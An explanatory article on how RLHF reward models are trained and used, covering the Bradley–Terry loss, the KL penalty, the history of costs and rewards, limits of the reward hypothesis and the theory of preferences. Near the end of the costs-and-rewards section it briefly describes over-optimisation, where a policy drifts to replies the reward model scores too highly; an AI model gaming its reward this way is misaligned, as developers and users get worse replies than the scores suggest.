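# Reward models in RLHF: costs, rewards, preferences and what is publicly known about them

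## How a reward model is trained and what it does in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system when nobody can write down a formula for a good output. People pick the better of two outputs. Developers train a network, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the original system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI trained ChatGPT this way in 2022, and Anthropic, Meta and NVIDIA have used the method for their own language models.

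Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for what it did, and adjusts to get more reward. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward. A request for a kinder letter or a clearer explanation comes with no score, so RLHF trains a reward model to supply one. The reward model first learns to predict human choices, and scoring well on its predictions then becomes the goal of the next training step. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, a 2023 paper by Nathan Lambert, Thomas Gilbert and Tom Zick, examines this change from prediction to goal.

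### From comparisons to a score

The standard recipe has three steps and dates from InstructGPT, a model that OpenAI described in 2022. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the first step uses roughly 10,000 example answers to teach a model the question-and-answer format, the second uses comparisons on 33,000 prompts to train the reward model, and the third uses 31,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning.

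The first step is necessary because a language model fresh from its initial training only continues text. In Lambert's example, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continues the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush, then adds fragments about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training a Llama 3.1 model further with RLHF and other methods, answers the same opening in two sentences and stops.

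In the second step, the model writes two or more replies to each prompt, and labellers compare them. This is more practical than asking people to write example answers, since most people can tell which of two poems is better even if they can't write a good one. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a system that learns from demonstrations struggles to outperform the demonstrator, and that people often don't demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine.

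The data used to train a reward model usually leave out how strongly a labeller preferred one reply to the other. For its early Claude models, Anthropic had labellers mark their preference on an eight-point scale with no option for a tie. Lambert notes in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone then reduces such marks to a preference pair, with one reply marked chosen and the other rejected.

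Developers usually build the reward model from the language model that came out of the first step. They add a small layer with a single output, which turns the network's internal state at the end of the reply into one number, the score r. The data contain no scores, only choices, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which assumes that the log-odds of choosing one reply over another equal the difference between their scores:

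P(first reply chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_second − r_first))

Training adjusts the network to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. For a single pair, the quantity to minimise (the loss) is the negative logarithm of the probability of the choice that the labeller made:

loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the reward model gives two replies scores of 1.2 and 0.4, the gap of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that a labeller chooses the first. The loss is log(1 + exp(−0.8)), or 0.37, if the labeller chose the first reply, and log(1 + exp(0.8)), or 1.17, if the labeller chose the second. Each training step raises the chosen reply's score relative to the rejected one's. The push is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the wrong outcome, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly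 with high confidence therefore change it very little.

When labellers disagree about which of two replies is better, the average loss is lowest at a finite gap between the scores. If 69 of every 100 labellers choose the first reply, the loss is lowest when that reply scores 0.8 higher. Labellers often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between labellers of 68% in an early project on summaries and 72% for InstructGPT.

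The 2023 paper prints the exponent with its sign reversed, as r_chosen − r_rejected. The loss as printed would train a reward model to score rejected replies higher than chosen ones. *REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a paper on evaluating reward models that Lambert co-wrote, gives the correct form. The mistake looks like a typesetting error, and nothing else in the 2023 paper depends on it.

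Only the differences between scores for replies to the same prompt carry information. Adding 100 to the score of every reply to one prompt leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that it also leaves unchanged the policy that training aims at. The policy is the language model in training, treated as a rule that assigns probabilities to replies. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the training data give no basis for comparing it with a score for a different prompt.

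### From a score to a trained model

In the third step, the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards the replies that scored well. This is simpler than reinforcement learning in games or robotics, because a whole reply counts as one action with one score and does not affect which prompt comes next. Another difference, Lambert points out, is that RLHF developers make the reward themselves, whereas the usual theory treats it as a fixed part of the environment that the learner's designer cannot change.

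They do not simply maximise the score. The objective contains a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

average score − β × KL(policy, starting policy)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the replies that the policy now writes. It is zero if the probabilities have not changed. The developers choose β, and a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

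In this example, the starting policy writes only the two earlier replies, with scores of 1.2 and 0.4, each half the time. With β at 0.4, three possible policies compare as follows.

| How often the policy writes the first reply | Average score | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 88% | 1.10 | 0.33 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 1.20 | 0.69 | 0.92 |

Going all the way to the better-scoring reply would raise the average score further, but the extra penalty outweighs the gain. The best policy is the one in the middle row, and it follows from an exact solution. With the definition of the KL divergence written out, the objective turns into a constant minus β times the divergence between the policy and one particular distribution:

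new probability = starting probability × exp(r/β) / Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. This distribution is the optimum because a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions match. In the example, the odds of the first reply over the second are multiplied by exp(0.8/0.4), about 7.4, so the first reply's probability is 7.4/8.4, or 88%.

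The size of a score gap therefore matters as well as the order. Doubling the gap to 1.6 leaves the ranking of the two replies unchanged but raises the first reply's share to 98%. RLHF can also turn a mild majority preference into near-uniform behaviour. At β = 1, the policy in this example would write the first reply 69% of the time, which is how often the reward model predicts that labellers would choose it. At β = 0.1, it would write that reply more than 99.9% of the time. The result also depends on the starting policy. If the first reply had started with a probability of 1%, it would have risen only to about 7% at β = 0.4.

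No developer computes this solution directly, because Z is a sum over every reply the model could write. Reinforcement learning approaches the solution by sampling, and a training run may stop well short of it or miss it.

The penalty is there for two reasons. Rafailov and colleagues stress that a reward model is accurate only on replies like those it was trained on, so a policy that moves far from those replies will get scores that no longer match what people would choose. The second reason would apply even if the reward model were flawless. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or texts if several tie. They cite work on translation, summarisation, dialogue and code in which training for reward alone made a model's output less fluent or less varied.

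From this, Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong way to frame this kind of training. The formula for the optimum has the form of Bayes' rule, with the starting policy as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. On this reading, a score is a reason to revise the probability of a reply rather than a quantity to maximize without limit. The equivalence is exact at the optimum but explains less about how the policy changes during training. They concede that it does not yet explain why, as Anthropic's researchers reported, the average score during training rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence.

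### Where the method came from

Kaufmann and colleagues trace RLHF to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues combined it with deep neural networks. People compared short clips of Atari play, a network learned to predict which clips they preferred, and the game-playing agent trained on those predictions. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language models in 2019, already using the KL penalty, and Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used it in 2020 to improve summaries. Two 2022 papers turned it into a general method for training assistants. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described InstructGPT, and Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described a model meant to be both helpful and harmless. When OpenAI announced ChatGPT later that year, it said it had used InstructGPT's methods with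 slight differences in data collection. The name RLHF came into use only towards the end of this period; Christiano and colleagues still wrote of preference-based reinforcement learning. Today RLHF is one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on web text. In some of the other stages, the reward comes from an automatic check of the answer.

### The argument of the 2023 paper

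Lambert, Gilbert and Zick treat this short history as the end of a much longer one, in which engineers, psychologists, economists and philosophers all contributed ideas. Their first thesis is that RLHF uses costs, rewards and preferences as if they were interchangeable, although they are different things. In control engineering, a cost is a formula that an engineer writes for a physical system. Reward is a concept from psychology that reinforcement learning adopted as a number to maximise. A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, and it can change with the occasion.

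The training objective combines preferences, rewards and costs. Developers fit r to preferences, then optimise it with an algorithm built to maximise rewards. They also specify a KL penalty in advance, much as a control engineer would specify a cost. The loss used to fit r gives meaning only to differences in r between two replies to the same prompt, which it treats as the log-odds that one is preferred to the other. The objective then trades r, unit for unit, against distance from the starting policy.

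Lambert goes further in his later lecture, where he calls the reduction of preferences to rewards the root cause of many of the biases in RLHF and says that the field inherited reinforcement learning's optimisers without its guarantees. He is right about the guarantees, since they assume a fixed reward and a learned score is a noisy estimate. But the difference in definition between preferences and rewards isn't enough to support his causal claim. A number fitted to people's choices might still be a serviceable training goal, and only experiments on trained reward models can show how well it works.

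The second thesis is that developers disclose little about their reward models, though they often cite them as central to their systems' performance. In 2023 the three authors could find very few open reward models and little description of how companies trained or evaluated theirs. In his lecture, Lambert still ranks collecting and processing preference data as the most opaque part of the training pipeline.

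To locate the weak points, the paper separates assumptions from presumptions. It uses "assumption" for a claim with theoretical backing in some field, where people have argued for it and stated its conditions. One example is that a single number can represent what an agent wants. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947 that this is possible for any agent whose preferences obey certain axioms. A presumption is something developers take for granted in order to build the system at all. The presumptions the paper lists include that pairwise comparisons can serve as a basis for human values, and that a reward model contains no preferences except those in the data collected to train it.

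This distinction affects how one would test RLHF. Bad reward models can't disprove a theorem, so it is more useful to test whether its conditions hold for paid labellers who compare chatbot replies. A presumption is unproven and may itself be false. The presumption about collected data seems doubtful from the start, because the reward model began as a language model already trained on a vast amount of human writing.

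## Costs and rewards as objectives fixed in advance

For decades, control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers worked on problems in which someone had fixed the objective before optimisation began. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) argue that RLHF inherited their algorithms and also some assumptions that suit such problems but may not hold elsewhere: that a higher reward means better behaviour, that an optimal solution exists, and that a finite amount of data is enough to reach it. Judging these assumptions requires knowing what costs and rewards are, and a small control problem is a good place to start.

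### A cost function and its optimum

Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane and u the controller's correction at each time step, so that the next position is x' = x + u. The engineer wants the vehicle to stay near the centre without violent steering, so the cost of one step is defined as x² + u². The task is to choose corrections that minimize the sum of these costs over all future steps.

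Doubling the starting distance and every correction would quadruple every cost, so the smallest achievable total from position x must have the form p·x² for some number p. After any correction, the best the controller can do is to pay the smallest total from the new position. Therefore

p·x² = minimum over u of [x² + u² + p·(x + u)²]

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −p·x/(1 + p). Substituting this into the equation gives p² = 1 + p, a simple case of the Riccati equation from control engineering. Its positive solution is p ≈ 1.618, so the best correction is u ≈ −0.618x.

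A vehicle that starts one metre off centre and moves to 0.38 metres, then to 0.15, and so on, has a total cost of 1.618, the lowest any rule can achieve. Jumping to the centre in one step would cost 2, and halving the distance at each step would cost 1.667.

The engineer chose the cost formula, and a different formula would have produced a different optimum. If steering counts ten times as heavily, so that the cost is x² + 10u², the best correction shrinks to about −0.27x. The calculation gives no reason to prefer one weight to the other. An engineer decides that by thinking about passengers and tyres, or by trying both weights and watching the vehicle. Once the weights are set, nobody has to find out how bad a position is, because the engineer's formula defines its cost, which is 1 at one metre off centre.

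### Reward in psychology and in Markov decision processes

The word "reward" came from the study of animals. In the 1890s Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes that they could open by pulling a loop or stepping on a platform, and found that they escaped faster over repeated trials. His law of effect holds that an animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in a situation where satisfaction has followed it. B. F. Skinner, who studied lever-pressing in rats in the 1930s, dropped the reference to satisfaction and counted an event as a reinforcer if it made the preceding behaviour more frequent. A psychologist using this definition discovers what is rewarding to an animal rather than deciding it. Lambert and colleagues describe reward in this tradition as a scale of how good an action is. That description fits the later use in computing better than it fits Skinner's, because a food pellet could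 strengthen a habit whether or not the habit was good for the rat.

Reinforcement learning kept the word "reward" and defined it mathematically as part of a Markov decision process. This process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities and rewards depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps later has weight γᵗ, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The learner looks for the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

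The value of a state is that expected sum, counted from the state onwards under the best policy. It satisfies the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maximum over a of [r(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

The equation for the vehicle was of this kind, with a minimum in place of the maximum and no discount.

An action that earns no immediate reward can still have a higher value than one that does. Suppose a rat can press a lever for one pellet per step, or spend a step walking to a second lever that gives two per step. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, being at the second lever is worth 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so the walk is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, while staying at the first lever is worth 10. Lowering γ to 0.4 reverses the choice, because the walk is then worth about 1.3 and staying about 1.7.

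Psychologists draw a similar distinction between primary and secondary rewards, as Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) explain in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* Evolution made food a primary reward because it mattered for reproduction. A secondary reward is something an animal has learned to associate with a primary one, and learned values play the same role in reinforcement learning. Singh and colleagues add that reinforcement learning theory applies to rewards from any source, provided they are bounded. They therefore asked which reward function a designer should give a learner.

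In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, the learner lived on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness, the quantity the experimenters cared about, rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty learner could not eat. The experimenters tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The function that translated fitness directly, giving a positive reward when the learner was not hungry and zero otherwise, did very poorly. The best function also penalised thirst, by 0.04 while the learner was hungry, and every function that beat the best purely fitness-based one included some penalty for thirst. Some functions rewarded quenching thirst so much that the learner ate too rarely.

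So the most useful reward did not measure the experimenters' goal. A perfect learner could have worked out from the reward for eating that water was useful, but this one had limited time and did better with a hint. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish between using a reward to define a task and using it to make the task easier to learn.

### How control theory and trial-and-error learning met

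Richard Bellman published his paper on Markov decision processes in 1957. According to *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019), it arose from a problem about replacing equipment. Ronald Howard's 1960 book gave another method for solving Markov decision processes. Both men assumed that the engineer knew the probabilities and the rewards, and neither was modelling animals. Control engineers began using psychologists' vocabulary in the 1960s, for instance in a 1965 paper by Waltz and Fu on "reinforcement learning control systems". Early systems of this kind learned from reward signals by supervised learning. Harry Klopf brought back trial-and-error learning in a 1972 report for the US Air Force.

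Two algorithms then joined the traditions by letting a program solve the Bellman equation through acting and observing the results, where engineers had used a known model of the system's probabilities. Richard Sutton's temporal-difference learning (1988) estimates the values of states from experience. After each step, the learner adds the reward it received to the discounted estimate for the state it reached, r + γV(s'), and moves its old estimate V(s) part of the way towards that sum. Chris Watkins's Q-learning does the same for pairs of state and action. In 1992 Watkins and Peter Dayan proved that its estimates converge to the correct values, provided that the learner keeps trying every action in every state.

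Lambert and colleagues credit the idea of future utility to control theory and to a 1960 paper on adaptive circuits by Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff. Control theory is the right field, but the paper seems to be the wrong source. Widrow and Hoff gave a rule for adjusting weights in proportion to an error, which temporal-difference learning resembles. The sum of future costs or rewards is Bellman's V, which was already in print in 1957.

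### Whether a cost is only a reward with its sign changed

Multiplying a cost by minus one makes it a reward, as Lambert notes in his newsletter, Interconnects. A learner that receives −(x² + u²) at each step and maximises the total will apply the same control as the engineer's controller, −0.618x. If the sign is the only difference, then the move from costs to rewards, the first step in the 2023 paper's history, changed nothing.

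The objection is mathematically correct. Minimising a sum is the same as maximising its negative, so every theorem about costs has a corresponding theorem about rewards. Costs and rewards still differ in where the number comes from and what could show it to be wrong.

| Number | Who or what sets it | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a position in the lane | An engineer, by formula | The vehicle drives badly at the minimum |
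| Score in a video game | The rules of the game | Nothing, if a high score is the aim |
| Primary reward in an animal | Evolution | Animals that pursue it leave fewer offspring |
| Score from a reward model | A network fitted to labellers' choices | People choose the lower-scoring reply, or the policy learns to write bad ones |

An engineer who sets the cost of a lane position to x² may have chosen a poor objective, but the formula cannot be inaccurate, because there is nothing for it to match. A reward model can be a poor objective and can also measure people's preferences inaccurately, giving the higher score to a reply that they like less. Developers can test for this inaccuracy by checking the model's scores against a new set of human comparisons.

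In practice, engineers tend to write costs that vary smoothly, so that the direction of improvement is clear at every point, whereas the reward in a game may be zero almost everywhere. Lambert's example in the Interconnects post is a pole hinged to a cart. A reinforcement learning agent easily learns to keep the pole balanced, because it gets a reward for every step the pole stays upright. Swinging the pole up from below is harder if the reward comes only near the top. But the difference is a matter of habit, since an engineer can write a sparse cost and a game can have a smooth reward. A reward model is closer to a control cost in one respect, because its developers have the whole function and can compute it for any reply, while a learner in a game discovers a reward only by receiving it.

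Costs and rewards are the same mathematical object with different histories. Lambert and his co-authors call the differences among costs, rewards and preferences "ontological", which is too strong for costs and rewards. The word fits better for the step to a learned score, where the number becomes an estimate of something outside the system.

### Random rewards and changing preferences

Lambert and colleagues also contrast rewards and costs with preferences by their stability. They write that designers of reinforcement learning assumed rewards and costs were "stable and determinative", so a given state and action always returned a certain value. The Interconnects post calls both "deterministic functions", and Lambert repeats the point in his textbook, where the return is a fixed number.

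The theory allows the reward for a given state and action to be random, as long as its distribution stays the same. A slot machine that pays ten coins one time in twenty has an expected reward of half a coin. Because the learner maximises expected reward, a machine that paid half a coin every time would lead to the same best policy. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, treat a reward as an observation from an environment that may itself be random. Abel and colleagues consider only deterministic rewards, but they list this as a simplifying assumption.

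The Bradley–Terry model can represent labellers who choose the first of two replies 69% of the time, because it treats their choices as random draws with a fixed probability. The difficulty arises when that probability changes, for example when a labeller tires of bullet points after reading two hundred answers full of them. In theory, an engineer could make the probability fixed again by including the labeller's recent history in the state. But a reward model's input is only the prompt and the reply, so it learns an average over moods, dates and people.

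Once trained, the reward model is as deterministic as any cost function. It gives the same prompt and reply the same score throughout reinforcement learning, until the developers retrain it. The optimiser therefore has the fixed objective that its designers assumed. If people's preferences change before then, the scores no longer match them, and nothing in the optimisation reflects the change.

### What a single reward can express

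A stable reward may still fail to capture the goal, though Sutton's 2004 reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. In 2021, Silver, Sutton and colleagues made the stronger claim that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence and the abilities that go with it. In one of their examples, an agent rewarded only for collecting round pebbles, in a world as rich as the real one, might have to understand tides, persuade people to help, and found a company. They offer no guarantee about how fast such an agent would learn.

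This bolder claim has little bearing on RLHF. Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities, so the choice of reward hardly matters to them. Developers who use RLHF start with a model that already has the abilities and want it to behave in a particular way, which makes the choice of reward crucial. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2022), in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI*, object on related grounds to relying on a single number. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, traces the claim to the economists' *Homo economicus* and to radical behaviourism, though these origins don't settle whether it is true. Lambert argues on Interconnects that the need for preference models shows that reward was never going to work on its own. But a preference model's output is itself a reward, and Silver and colleagues expressly include rewards from human feedback.

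RLHF does depend on the older hypothesis, at least for the goal of writing good replies. One version of the hypothesis is trivially true. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) points out that if the goal is to follow a particular deterministic policy, it can be expressed as a reward of +1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. Writing that reward requires knowing the right action in every state, and a developer who knew this for a chatbot would not need a reward model.

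Abel and colleagues looked at goals that several policies satisfy, such as "always move in the same direction" on a grid. Always going north, south, east or west is acceptable, but no reward that depends only on the current position and move ranks these four policies above all the others.

A case with two states and two actions shows why. The designer accepts any policy that takes different actions in the two states. Suppose the states alternate whatever the learner does. Each policy's total reward is then the sum of two parts, one for its action in each state. The two acceptable policies together contain the same four parts as the two unacceptable ones, so both pairs have the same combined total. If both acceptable policies reach the maximum, both unacceptable ones must too.

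Such goals turn up even in random samples. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express. They also gave an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists and reports failure otherwise.

The same argument applies to a chatbot. A developer may be equally happy with British or American spelling, as long as the model keeps to one of them. A reward model scores each reply as a whole, separately from other replies, so it can enforce consistent spelling within a reply but not across replies to different prompts. If all-British and all-American policies both reach the highest average score, so does a policy that switches spelling from prompt to prompt.

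Silviu Pitis showed another limit in 2019, which is that a reward with a fixed discount can't represent some preferences over time. In his example, someone walks along a cliff forever on a high path worth 50, a middle path worth 0 or a low path worth 100, and may step down but not climb back. He also assigns values to the routes that step down, and no reward with a fixed discount fits all the values. With a discount γ of 0.9, the rewards that fit the other routes make the high path worth −30 and the middle path −20, which reverses their order. Pitis proposes a discount that varies with the state and action, and *AdaGamma* (2026) is a recent method of this kind. He also proved that there is always a reward with a fixed discount whose optimal policy is the right one. That reward may still misrank the suboptimal policies, and a learner that never reaches the optimum has to choose among them.

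Combining goals raises a similar problem. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives the example of an agent that gets 0.3 for each step of work, with a discount factor of 0.9, and 0.5 for each step of play, with a discount factor of 0.5. Working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever 1.00, but playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today and plans to work from tomorrow, but it faces the same choice each day and ends up playing forever. Pitis proves that, in general, no Markov reward can combine such goals consistently. Combining them consistently is possible if the discount factors are equal or if the agent keeps a record of what it has done.

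In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They take a goal to be a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them. Four of their conditions are the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which guarantee that some numerical score for whole histories represents the ranking. The fifth is that placing the same step in front of two histories may shrink the difference in score between them, but only by a factor that depends on the step and not on the histories. A goal meets all five conditions exactly when some reward for single steps, with a discount that may vary from step to step, produces the same ranking. They have also formalised the theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

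Their conditions explain the counterexamples. The two-state goal violates the fifth condition because the better action in the second state depends on what the learner did in the first. A goal with a hard limit, such as being as helpful as possible while keeping average harm below a threshold, can violate two of the other four. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives similar conditions for goals that involve several objectives or an attitude to risk.

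If a goal meets the first four conditions but not the fifth, a reward still exists but depends on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues set this case aside because a learner with limited memory may not be able to compute such a reward. This case is normal for a reward model, which processes the prompt and the complete reply before giving a score.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell studied the reverse of the usual problem. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would make observed behaviour optimal. Someone who watched the vehicle correct its position by −0.618x at every step might infer the cost x² + u². Twice that cost fits equally well, and so does (u + 0.618x)², which penalises any departure from the observed rule. A cost of zero everywhere also fits, because it makes all behaviour optimal.

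These candidate objectives give the same corrections for the original vehicle but different ones for others. If new steering doubles the effect of each correction, so that x' = x + 2u, the best correction under x² + u² becomes about −0.414x. Under (u + 0.618x)² it remains −0.618x, which now carries the vehicle past the centre. Predicting the best correction in a new situation therefore requires the correct objective, which the observed behaviour does not identify, so Ng and Russell described the whole set of rewards that fit.

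Reward models address a problem closely related to inverse reinforcement learning. Abel and colleagues list both behaviour and comparisons as evidence from which one can infer a reward. Yet Lambert and colleagues observe that papers on RLHF hardly mention inverse reinforcement learning, which they attribute to the engineering route by which a stable method emerged. There are also technical reasons. Inverse reinforcement learning in its original form treats the demonstrator as optimal, which people writing example answers are not. Many of its algorithms also solve a new reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation with a large language model. With comparisons, developers can fit the scores without training any policy. Comparisons also rule out a reward that is zero everywhere, because it would predict a 50% chance for every choice.

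Comparisons still leave some ambiguity. A labeller may choose the longer reply because it is better or because they did not read it closely, and the recorded choice is the same. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that one cannot infer a person's preferences from behaviour without some assumption about how the person errs, and in RLHF that assumption is the Bradley–Terry model.

### What carries over when a whole reply is one action

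A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. But RLHF treats the finished reply as a single action, and Lambert and colleagues add that the discount is 1. The Markov decision process then becomes a contextual bandit, a decision problem with no later steps. The Bellman equation loses its second term, and the value of a prompt, leaving aside the KL penalty, is the highest score any reply to it can get.

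Because there is nothing to discount, Pitis's examples cannot arise, and the fifth condition of Bowling and colleagues no longer matters. The four conditions for having a numerical score at all still apply, and the problem of consistency across prompts remains. This simplification holds only when each reply stands alone. In a long conversation or a task with many steps, an early reply affects what comes later, so the developers again have to decide how to weigh the present against the future.

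The assumption that optimal solutions exist is better justified in this setting than Lambert and his co-authors suggest in their 2023 paper. They write that most cost and reward functions can return an explicit optimal behaviour, "whereas models of human preferences cannot". But with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, a prompt has finitely many possible replies, so at least one of them has the highest score. With the KL penalty, the optimal policy has an exact formula. Computing it is much harder than solving the one quadratic equation that gave the vehicle's optimum, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^470 different replies of 100 tokens.

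The presumption that finite data can reach the optimum in complex environments is false if it means that finite data is guaranteed to do so. Watkins and Dayan's proof applies only in the limit of infinite experience. The successes that the 2023 paper lists, in Go, drone racing and the control of fusion reactors, show that performance was very good, not that it was optimal. Very good performance is usually all a developer needs, though. In RLHF, the only scarce data are human comparisons. The reward model can score as many replies as the computing budget allows, but further optimisation cannot make up for missing comparisons.

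The last assumption, that a higher reward means better behaviour, is the most doubtful. It holds for the vehicle only because the engineer defines better behaviour as lower cost. On the grid, the experimenters had to search thousands of reward functions to find one that led the agent to the most food. Lambert and colleagues add a proviso about transformations that leave the best policy unchanged, citing 1999 work by Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell. A designer may add γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, for any function Φ of the state, without changing which policies are optimal. With a discount of 1, these additions cancel from one token to the next. If Φ is zero at the end, they sum to −Φ(prompt), which raises or lowers the scores of all replies to that prompt by the same amount.

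An average score can go up because the mix of prompts has changed, without any improvement in the replies. Even on a fixed set of prompts, a higher score no longer indicates a better reply once the policy starts producing replies that the reward model scores inaccurately. This failure is known as over-optimisation.

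## What a preference is and when it can be written as a number

In the lane-keeping problem, an engineer decided what counted as bad, whereas in RLHF that information comes from labellers. The reward model is trained on records of which reply each labeller clicked. A click can be evidence of several things, and not all of them support a numerical score.

### Four meanings of a click

Suppose a labeller compares two replies to a question about sleeping badly. The first is long and funny, and mentions that coffee in the late afternoon can keep people awake at midnight. The second is short and plain, and doesn't mention coffee. Her written instructions tell her to favour the shorter reply if both are accurate. She enjoyed the first reply, but she clicks the second because she judges it better by the instructions. The first would do her more good, because she sleeps badly and drinks coffee at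 five, but she read it too quickly to notice.

What she wants, what she chooses, what she judges better by a given standard and what is good for her are four separate things. If she pressed the wrong button, her choice would differ from her judgement. If the dull reply had contained the advice about coffee, the reply she liked would no longer be the one that was good for her. The training data do not show which of these cases occurred.

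The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats a preference as a subjective comparison, in which someone ranks one thing above another. On this definition, a preference is a state of mind, unlike a choice, which is an action. People can have preferences they cannot act on, such as preferring to win one lottery prize over another.

The labeller's click fits this definition poorly, because she ranks replies by the criteria in her instructions. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) call such labels "goodness-of-a-kind" judgements, which answer questions such as how well a reply follows an instruction or how harmless it is. They dispute the description by OpenAI's researchers of InstructGPT as aligned with the stated preferences of a specific group of people, since the labellers were applying criteria that OpenAI gave them. They are right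 about paid labellers with detailed instructions, but a user who clicks a thumbs-up button without instructions is closer to reporting what she likes.

### From wagers to utility

The idea that wants can be weighed against each other grew out of gambling. Antoine Arnauld and Pierre Nicole ended their *Logic* of 1662, known as the Port-Royal Logic, with a chapter on decisions about the future. They complained that people consider the size of a gain or loss but forget its probability. In their example, ten players stake one crown each and the winner takes everything. Each player may win nine crowns or lose one, and is nine times as likely to lose, so the average gain is zero: 0.1 × 9 − 0.9 × 1 = 0. If the organiser of a lottery keeps a tenth of the stakes, each player loses 0.1 crowns on average. They used the same reasoning to argue that people who panic at thunder are too afraid, because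 lightning kills at most one person in two million.

These sums are in crowns, and a crown matters more to a beggar than to a banker. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli replaced the money with its usefulness to the person who receives it, and Maskin (2015), in *Normative vs. Positive Models*, names him as a precursor of the modern theory of choice. Jeremy Bentham later proposed to weigh every pleasure and pain by its intensity, duration, certainty and several other dimensions, but he had no instrument for doing so. Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that, without an accurate way to measure pleasure, social scientists should use only the order of people's preferences. If only the order matters, utilities of 3, 2 and 1 carry the same information as 300, 5 and 1.

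In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed dropping the mental side also and defining preference through choice, an approach called revealed preference. Someone who takes X when Y is available reveals that X is at least as good for her as Y. To be consistent, she must not take Y instead of X on another occasion when both are available. Most economists adopted the mathematics but, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, kept the mental notion of preference.

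Frank Ramsey found a way to work out from someone's choices how strongly she prefers one thing to another. His essay "Truth and Probability" was written in 1926 and published in 1931. *Ramsey's Representation Theorem* explains the difficulty it starts from, which is that a choice between bets depends on both what someone wants and what she believes. Ramsey looked for an event that she cares about only because of the prizes attached to it, such as a coin toss. Suppose she would rather have a book than a pen, but doesn't mind whether she gets the book on heads and the pen on tails or the other way round. She must then think heads and tails equally likely, so fifty-fifty bets can be used to measure how much she wants each prize, written as u. If an even chance of A or D is exactly as good to her as an even chance of B or C, then u(A) + u(D) = u(B) + u(C), so the step from B up to A is as large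 as the step from D up to C.

Lambert and colleagues call Ramsey's essay the first quantitative application of these ideas, but Bernoulli had applied them quantitatively almost two centuries earlier, and the *Port-Royal Logic* contained calculations even before that. Ramsey's innovation was to derive probabilities and utilities together from a person's preferences.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

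John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern made the task easier by taking the probabilities as known. Their theorem concerns preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. It has four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries L and M, the person prefers L, prefers M, or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L is at least as good as M, and M is at least as good as N, then L is at least as good as N.
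- Continuity: if L is better than M and M is better than N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: L is at least as good as M exactly when a chance p of L, with N otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of M, with N otherwise. This must hold for every N and every p above zero.

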